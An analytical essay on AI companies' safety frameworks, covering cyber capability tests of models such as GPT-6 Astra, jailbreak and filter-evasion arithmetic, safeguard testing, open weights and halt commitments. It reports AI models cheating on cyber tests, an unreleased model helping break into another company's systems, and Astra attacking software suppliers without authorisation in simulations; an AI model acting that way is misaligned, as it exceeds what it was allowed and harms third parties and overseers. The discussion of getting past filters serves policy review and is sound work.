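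The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well, averaging 71.4 percent on the expert tasks in the institute's advanced set, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because its models had become too good for it.

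Exploit benchmarks are more realistic because they use flaws from real software. In ExploitBench, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. Graders check for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any commands the attacker chooses. The test resembles an attack on someone who has not yet installed the patch.

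GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but the score may partly reflect memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same engine, and used that one instead.

OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on these was 31.5 percent, down from 100 percent on ExploitBench, but the two tests appear to use different scoring. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. If 31.5 percent is the rate for single attempts, a model with that chance on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts about 85 percent of the time (1 − 0.685^5). The true figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others, but memory probably explains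 less of the fall than the raw scores suggest.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, makes a useful comparison. The table includes the automated tests for which OpenAI stated both models' scores.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | find flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
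| Sandbox Bench | break out of software that confines or filters other programs | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The gap between the two models was largest on Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days. It was much smaller on the test of finding flaws in browser engines, and that result alone would not easily explain why OpenAI put the models in different categories.

Automated scores can also mislead. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used, so it added a second AI model to check. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber tests, so some high scores may come from shortcuts. It has also found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

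### Simulated networks

Most real attacks involve more than one flaw. An intruder typically gets into one machine, steals passwords, moves to others and reaches something valuable. AISI tests whether AI models can do this in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second. No model had completed Cooling Tower when AISI first tested GPT-5.5. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the first round and 3 of 10 in the later one.

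These samples are too small to measure success rates precisely. Three successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so GPT-5.5 may not have improved at all between the rounds. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not done, so a company that applies a threshold only when it releases a model under a new name could miss this kind of change.

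The simulations are also easier to attack than real networks. The attacker starts with access, and no defenders are watching for intruders. AISI notes that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A success therefore shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed against a well-run company.

Results from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, suggest that stealth is a separate skill from breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 59 percent on ten long attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On shorter tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. A model that gets much better at breaking in but no better at hiding may be most dangerous to organisations that do not monitor their networks.

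### Real software

The most realistic tests use current software with no planted flaws. The tester gives the model a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model has to work out how to achieve it. Nobody knows beforehand whether a usable flaw exists, so a failure is hard to interpret. A success is much more informative, because the model has done what an attacker would need to do.

Irregular's FrontierCyber is a set of 226 such challenges based on ordinary software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent).

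| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One of them, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

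The difficulty labels are predictions, and not very accurate. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The Elite category has only seven challenges, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time. The result is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the best-defended systems are beyond Astra.

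### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the threshold, which no OpenAI model had reached before. The company had by then delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections, and it released the model on 3 September.

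The 1 September announcement cited three main results: the perfect score on ExploitBench, a much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the 20 recent browser-engine flaws, and successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. During the test on the 20 flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

ExploitBench has the most striking score but is the weakest evidence for the rating, because the Critical definition requires zero-day exploits and ExploitBench provides known flaws along with their patches. The internal test has the same limitation, apart from the two zero-days that Astra found by itself. The rating therefore depends mostly on the browser and operating system results.

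OpenAI calls these tests "expert-led". According to the system card of 3 September, the experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but OpenAI did not allow them to supply ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the software's source code, ordinary research tools and access to the web, and it could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from controlling the rest of the computer. The attack worked when the browser opened a single file. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

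In the operating-system test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to develop an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker would first need some other way to get into such an account, so this exploit alone would not let a stranger in from the internet.

### Matching the evidence to the definition

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The table compares the wording of the first, which concerns zero-day exploits, with the published evidence.

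| Words in the definition | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | working attacks on a browser and an operating system | met |
| "all severity levels" | severe flaws in both products, and a range of others in Irregular's tests | likely, but a judgement |
| "many" | two products named in OpenAI's own expert-led tests | a judgement |
| "hardened" | the official browser release and a hardened operating system | met for these two products, doubtful more widely |
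| "real-world critical systems" | widely used software, but no power grid, bank or factory | depends on the meaning of "critical" |
| "without human intervention" | no expert help, but one request to adapt the browser attack | very nearly met |

The word "many" is the hardest part of the threshold to satisfy. OpenAI can argue that browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended programs in the world, so a model that breaks one of each within two days could probably break many others. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on only two cases, and OpenAI did not say how many products it tried. Two successes in two attempts would be strong evidence, while two in 20 would suggest that most hardened software had withstood the model.

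OpenAI's plain-language summary is also slightly weaker than the definition. It describes Astra as able to exploit many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", while the definition allows no human intervention. This difference hardly matters for the browser test, in which the only known intervention was a short request, but it could matter for a future model that needs occasional hints.

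The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's long scenarios are relevant to this condition, but they took place in controlled environments. OpenAI has published no test in which Astra carried out a complete attack on a well-defended organisation. OpenAI did not say which condition it thought Astra had met, but its summary closely matches the first.

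The text of the original announcement left out the success rate on the 20 recent flaws, the time the attacks took, the limits on expert help and the weaker browser build. Readers needed these facts to judge the rating, and the system card supplied most of them two days later. OpenAI stated the 31.5 percent figure in the text of an appendix on 22 September.

The two documents also differ on the operating-system attack. The announcement said Astra had combined several flaws, while the system card said Astra had found several and used one of them to complete the exploit. A single flaw would be enough to meet the definition, but combining several usually takes more skill.

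OpenAI is still withholding the product names and exploit details, which is justified while users may be running unpatched versions. It could safely publish how many products it tested and the number of failures, which would help readers more than the names. It could also report whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the same browser and operating-system tasks. Without that comparison, these two tests show that Astra is very capable, but not how far ahead it is of a model rated High.

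### How outside results bear on the rating

Irregular's results support part of OpenAI's case. Irregular confirmed that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in real products, and concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". But it observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result.

The test conditions may explain the difference. In the challenge where Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape. OpenAI's experts left the sandbox on, and Astra escaped it. OpenAI also gave the model web access, whereas Irregular kept it off the public internet. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened", a word that neither OpenAI's definition nor Irregular's summary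 explains.

In late September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding concerns what the model does without permission, so it doesn't settle whether Astra can break hardened systems. But it matters for how OpenAI uses the rating, because the company requires protection against harmful actions the model starts itself as well as against malicious users.

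On balance, OpenAI was right to treat Astra as Critical, though the published evidence does not prove that the model met every part of the definition. If OpenAI had waited for successful attacks on dozens of hardened products, it would have learned that the model was Critical only after the model had become far more dangerous. OpenAI would have been clearer if it had described the rating as partly precautionary, as it does for biology.

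The boundary will be harder to apply to a model whose abilities fall between those of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rating the smaller GPT-6 Sol as High was an easy decision for OpenAI, because the model's success rate on the 20 recent flaws was 5.5 percent and it solved only one of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges. If the next model solves five of those challenges and breaks into a browser but not an operating system, outsiders could not tell which rating to expect, because OpenAI states trigger scores for its biological tests but none for its cyber tests.

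### Whether to hold back a model that defenders need

If a model helps both attackers and defenders, a threshold that delays its release could leave software less secure. In August, OpenAI argued that models with advanced cyber capabilities should help defenders find and fix flaws "before attackers do". After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws the model had found, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

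The case for a quick, broad release is stronger if attackers will soon have a similar model. In 2026 AISI tested two models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company holds its model back for a year, attackers might therefore get similar abilities elsewhere before defenders can use the company's model.

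However, the institute cautioned that this result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint British and American test later showed that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also trailed the leading closed American models. Even a four-month delay could help defenders if they use it well.

The main argument for restricting release is that defenders are slower than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing and persuade every user to install it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures how well a model can use this information, and Astra's perfect score suggests that people who install patches late will be in more danger than before.

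The value of giving defenders a new model before attackers depends as much on users installing patches as on the model itself. Suppose the model can find 1,000 equally serious flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers start with all the openings those flaws create. If defenders get it first and fix 800 of the flaws, and half of all users install each fix, attackers who get the model later will still find 60 percent of the original openings (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). If 90 percent of users install each fix, 28 percent remain.

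Companies can also give some users more access than others. OpenAI places fewer restrictions on approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue, it also completed every request in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests outside the programme's intended scope, it fully completed 3.5 percent.

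These figures weaken the claim that restricting a model necessarily deprives defenders of it. They also show that a defender's access depends heavily on getting approval. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies may have more trouble qualifying. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's programme, but the company is expanding it in phases, and anyone still waiting has a model that refuses nearly all requests for a demonstration exploit.

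Google's framework lets the company consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Under such a rule, one careless release could end defenders' head start even if every other company wanted to preserve it.

A cyber threshold is therefore most useful as a trigger for staged access. Defenders should get the model first, and the company should widen access as those defenders fix the flaws it finds. To commit to this, the company would have to decide in advance who must get access before general release, for how long, and how many of the serious flaws must be patched by then. None of the thresholds in the first table includes such a condition.

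## Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

A company can release a model that has crossed a threshold if safeguards make the remaining risk low enough. Companies released Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra this way, so judging the safeguards often matters more than judging whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### What counts as good enough

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework doesn't say how much risk may remain. To minimize a risk is to make it as small as possible, while "sufficiently" implies that a smaller reduction is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

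Anthropic's 2025 policy required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections it adopted with Opus 4, interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone make and use a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. Anthropic set no numerical target because it had no solid statistics on the risk. It also rejected two stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path to harm or to block the likely ones with complete certainty.

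Almost nobody would defend those two readings, but the same policy contains a more serious alternative. Its criterion for attack testing requires the company to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. A safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still fail this test if a realistic attacker with enough time would probably get past it.

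The two companies also differ on whether a competitor's weaker safeguards can justify relaxing their own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to keep at least its 2025 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer, which is easy if that developer has no safeguards.

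### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

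This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, but that person also answers for the company's revenue. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the framework does not specifically require it to disclose when the chief executive overrules the group. A reviewer should ask what the group recommended as well as what the company decided.

### Which step each safeguard blocks

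| Safeguard | Step it should block | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | the model learns what an attacker needs | the model's general skills fill the gap, or the attacker supplies the material |
| Refusal training | the model agrees to help | the attacker disguises the request |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | a dangerous request or answer gets through | the filter does not recognise the danger |
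| Account checks and limited access | an attacker gets a less restricted version | the attacker uses a trusted customer's account |
| Monitoring and bans | an attacker keeps getting help for weeks | the company notices too late, or the attacker opens new accounts |
| Protection of the weights | an attacker runs a private copy | an outsider or employee steals the weights |

Each of these needs its own test. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, but now calls that approach "flawed". A model that refuses ordinary test questions may still answer someone who has spent a week learning how to get past its refusals.

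How much a safeguard helps depends on the threat model. Anthropic assumed that a novice making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A filter that repeatedly blocked those answers could ruin the project even if it missed some requests. A hacker may need only one working exploit, so the same filter would offer less protection.

For cyberattacks, the company also has to guard against the model acting harmfully on its own. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after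 the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### Why a 95 percent filter can be weak

If a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests, an attacker who can rephrase a request and try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20), assuming the attempts are independent. xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 has the same weakness.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with one account has a 14 percent chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.95^3). An attacker with seven accounts gets 21 attempts, which raises the chance to 66 percent. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. OpenAI's framework suggests testing this by having people try to create several accounts without being noticed.

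In practice the attempts are rarely independent, because a trick that gets past a filter once will often work again. In an extreme case, 5 percent of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest never succeed. If all attackers send the same number of requests, the filter still stops 95 percent of requests. The table compares the cases for an attacker who needs one answer and for one who needs 30.

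| How the filter fails | Chance of getting one answer | Chance of getting all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with 20 attempts per question | 64% | about 1 in 600,000 |
| Independently, with one account and a ban after three blocks | 14% | practically zero |
| 5 percent of attackers have a trick that always works | 5% | 5% |

Correlated failures make a single answer harder to get but a long project far easier to complete. They also make the ban ineffective against attackers who know a method that gets past the filter, because these attackers are never blocked and so nothing counts towards banning them. For a biological project that needs dozens of answers, the average block rate matters less than whether there is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question.

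### How hard testers tried

Anthropic designed its 2025 biological safeguards mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks. Language models screen requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones, while slower, more powerful models check for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic vets customers who need an exemption, pays contractors to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials, and offers up to $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal jailbreak.

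The best evidence for the filters came from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

Figures like these are much more useful than a statement that "experts tested the safeguards", because a reviewer can compare them with an attacker's resources. Fifty hours is not much for a group prepared to work for months. But the successful challengers were skilled and had a grading program that scored their answers. A terrorist would have no such program and might not recognise a wrong answer.

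The challenge also tested an earlier set of filters than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed filters were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. To check, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from a previous bounty programme. The new filters blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. This is reassuring about known attacks, but it doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one.

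Anthropic also argued that jailbroken answers are less useful. Across all eight questions in the public challenge, successful answers scored about 69 percent as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards, though they scored higher on one question. The overall gap probably overstates the loss of detail, because challengers moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it.

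### False alarms and response times

A filter's block rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a filter could stop every dangerous question by blocking all questions. Suppose users send a million biology questions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 a day. Only roughly one in every thousand blocked questions will be dangerous, and the staff who review them may well miss it.

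Anthropic's report doesn't give a false-alarm rate for everyday use, but it does give one for a set of advanced biology questions. The company retrained a filter on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent but raised the share of harmless questions blocked in that set from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The increase was small for a twentyfold improvement, though biologists might still object, since the filter was already blocking more than one in six of these harmless questions.

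Anthropic has since reduced the burden on biologists. In August 2026 it cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). After a change this large, a reviewer should ask for new attack tests, because the old ones were run on a stricter filter.

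A reviewer also needs to know how quickly the company can repair a failure. In 2025 Anthropic could train a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days. More fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix. All of these times start when the company learns of the jailbreak. If it takes 20 days to notice an attack and two days to repair the filter, halving the repair time shortens the period of danger by only one day. Attackers have a strong incentive to keep a jailbreak secret, so detection time is usually more important than repair time, and harder to measure.

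### From evidence to residual risk

None of these figures is an estimate of residual risk. The company has to connect them in a written argument, which other industries call a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A good safety case states its assumptions clearly enough for a reader to see which ones would change the conclusion if they were wrong.

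Anthropic's 2025 report examines seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, including buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's exemption and stealing the weights. It claims only that the "vast majority of attackers" would find stealing the weights very challenging, which does not rule out theft by the most capable ones.

The report's most useful claim is that Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. An outsider could check this forecast, which is rare in a document of this kind. But the protection it describes is surprisingly modest. If jailbreaks were available as often as the forecast allows, an attacker working for 60 days would have one on 6 to 12 of them, and could save up questions for those days.

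Anthropic argues that a novice needs advice throughout the project, as problems arise, and that jailbroken answers are usually worse. But the company admitted that it wasn't confident either way about whether brief help could be enough. If brief help is enough, much of the argument would fail, even if every test result was accurate.

### What happened to the safeguards afterwards

The most serious failure that Anthropic has since disclosed came from switched-off filters rather than a jailbreak. The company ran about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its bioweapon filters (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

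The 2025 safeguards report had covered this kind of failure, describing a period with the filters down as worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, but likely to be rare. It also included a promise to keep testing whether the safeguards worked consistently across products. The gap affected contractors and not the general public, and the number of exchanges does not show how many were dangerous. But attack testing on the main product, however extensive, would not have revealed the gap. A reviewer should ask for a list of every way people can reach the model, with evidence that the filters are running on each.

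Attack testing has improved. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison with bounties on its biological filters between April and September. The system lets the company find more weaknesses before attackers do. But attackers may build similar tools and spend very few hours of their own, which makes the 50-hour figure from the public challenge less reassuring.

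Monitoring can also detect suspicious biological work by real users, as it did with the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026, according to CBS News. The share of such work it detects is unknown, because nobody can count the cases it missed.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filters and bans work only while the company runs the model. A company that plans to publish the weights has to build its safeguards into the model itself, as the Chinese company Moonshot tried to do in October 2026.

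British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, did not block exploit development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That gave outside testers less than two weeks before the planned publication date.

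*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The model's predecessor scored 33 percent, so the removal prevented only 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth.

The most likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. A model that understands how software works can work out much of what it would have learned from the removed data. Removing data may work better in biology, where some dangerous knowledge is more specialised, though dangerous skills overlap with general ones there too.

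The cut was still worth making, because it doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and the tasks it can no longer do may include some that matter to attackers. Moonshot is not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, so it had not pledged to do even this much. But a reader told only that the company had "reduced hacking ability" would probably not guess that the new model was far better at hacking than the old one. Companies that report such a reduction should give all three numbers, which are available in Moonshot's case.

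### Why published weights are different

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a user can weaken it with further training. Further training can also restore some of the knowledge the developer left out, if the user can find suitable material.

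The developer also can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Forkast pointed out in its coverage of Kimi K3 that people can copy the weights and run them offline. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. In the retry example, an attacker with a private copy can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account.

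Companies that host open models can add their own filters, but attackers can choose a host with weak filters or run the model themselves. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments.

A reviewer should therefore judge an open model almost as if it had no safeguards, after testers have tried to retrain it for the dangerous task. Similarly, OpenAI's framework treats publishing the weights as a change that can require a new safeguards report, and suggests further training as part of the capability tests. When a model is below the threshold without any safeguards, the benefits of publishing its weights can still outweigh the risk, because researchers can study the model and defenders can run it on private systems.

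### When nobody can show that the safeguards work

As with capability tests, one successful attempt to get past the safeguards proves more than many failed ones. If a tester gets dangerous help from a model, the company learns that its safeguards can fail and what to repair. If a tester gets none in ten hours, the safeguards may be sound, but the company still lacks good evidence that they would stop a more determined attacker.

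Companies can easily treat this lack of evidence as good news. If critics have to prove that the safeguards fail, the company can release its model on time and the public bears the risk of undiscovered weaknesses. Critics also need access to the model to find these weaknesses, and the company controls that access.

Requiring the company to prove that its safeguards work has drawbacks too. Biologists and security staff wait longer for useful tools, and a less careful competitor may win the customers. If the required proof is impossible, the rule amounts to a ban.

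Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model's safeguards have a hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would lead to 1,000 expected deaths if it went unfixed for a year. Releasing the model immediately would then add 100 expected deaths. If three more months of testing would find and fix four out of five such flaws, that number would fall to 20. People can disagree about whether preventing 80 expected deaths justifies the delay, but they can't weigh the two if the company assumes its safeguards have no flaws beyond those it has found.

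The company should bear the burden of proof, because it has the model, the usage records and the money for tests. It should state in advance how much effort by what kind of attacker its safeguards must withstand, and hold back or restrict the model until testing indicates that they can. It should not have to prove that the risk is zero. OpenAI has accepted part of this principle, and now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

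How much evidence a company needs that its safeguards work should depend on whether it can reverse the release. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can release it to a small group of vetted users, watch for misuse and withdraw it if the safeguards fail. This limited release also provides some of the missing evidence about how well the safeguards work. A company can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so for a model over a threshold, it should treat safeguards that nobody can vouch for the same as safeguards known to fail, and not publish.

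## Halting development: why companies promise it and what happened in 2026

When no available safeguard is good enough, a company's last option is to stop work. All the Seoul signatories promised to do this in extreme cases, but each company decides in its own framework which work has to stop and when. These clauses had little practical effect until August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

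### Reasons to promise in advance

The main reason to decide early is that a company judges risk more honestly before it has a finished product to sell. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion in sales, and a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage that a month of extra safety work would prevent. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the delay is worth it. But once the model is finished, an executive who wants to release it only has to lower the estimate to 0.4 percent, which reduces the expected damage to $800 million. No test could show that the new estimate was wrong. The temptation is even stronger in practice, because the company would lose the sales while other people would suffer most of the damage.

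An early promise removes this temptation only if the company can't easily change it, and companies can rewrite their own frameworks. Backing out of a published promise is embarrassing, but that may hurt a company much less than losing a month of sales.

A second reason is that a model can do harm before its release. A thief might copy the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might attack something by itself. The last happened in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never intended to release helped break into another company's systems. A promise that covers only release would not have prevented this. Stopping training isn't enough either, because the weights still exist afterward. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). A halt commitment should also cover what happens to the models a company has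 already trained.

Companies also want governments and their own staff to trust them. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. People leave jobs for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that halt commitments keep staff, but better evidence that a company can be hurt by damage to its reputation for safety.

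The most ambitious hope is that rivals will match the promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

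Rivals copied the idea of a safety framework, and GovAI credits these frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But by the Future of Life Institute's count, four of the six companies with full halt clauses have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause even if rivals don't.

### What each company has promised to stop

The table compares the clauses. The rows for Google DeepMind and Meta give their 2025 wording, which both companies have since revised.

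| Framework | What triggers a halt | What stops | When work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | a model significantly increases an existing danger | release | when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | a model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent | further development | when OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |
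| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | residual risk is above an acceptable level | release | when more safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | a model's capabilities outrun the required safeguards | training and release | when the safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | no automatic trigger | the company decides | the company decides |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | a model reaches a warning level and adequate safeguards are not ready | possibly release or further development | when the company can apply adequate safeguards |
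| Meta, 2025 | a model gives significant help with a catastrophic attack (high), or would uniquely enable one (critical) | release (high) or development (critical) | when safeguards reduce the risk to a lower level |

OpenAI's Critical clause is the strictest of those still in force. It requires development to halt "until we have specified" suitable safeguards, so, read literally, it could let OpenAI end a halt by describing the safeguards without implementing them. Another part of the framework mostly closes this loophole by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. But OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it adopted the clause in April 2025, so nobody could tell in advance what would end a halt.

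The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law is weaker on this point. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high, but does not explicitly promise to stop training. OpenAI does write that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which suggests that other models may not be.

Google DeepMind's 2025 wording committed it to very little, since a hold was only one of the responses it might choose. Meta's wording was firmer, but Meta compared a model with the resources already available, so a rival's release could have stopped Meta's model from counting as critical without Meta invoking an exception.

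OpenAI's exception for rivals applies to Critical models as well as High ones, so another developer's careless release could shorten a halt. Google's current framework has a similar provision.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

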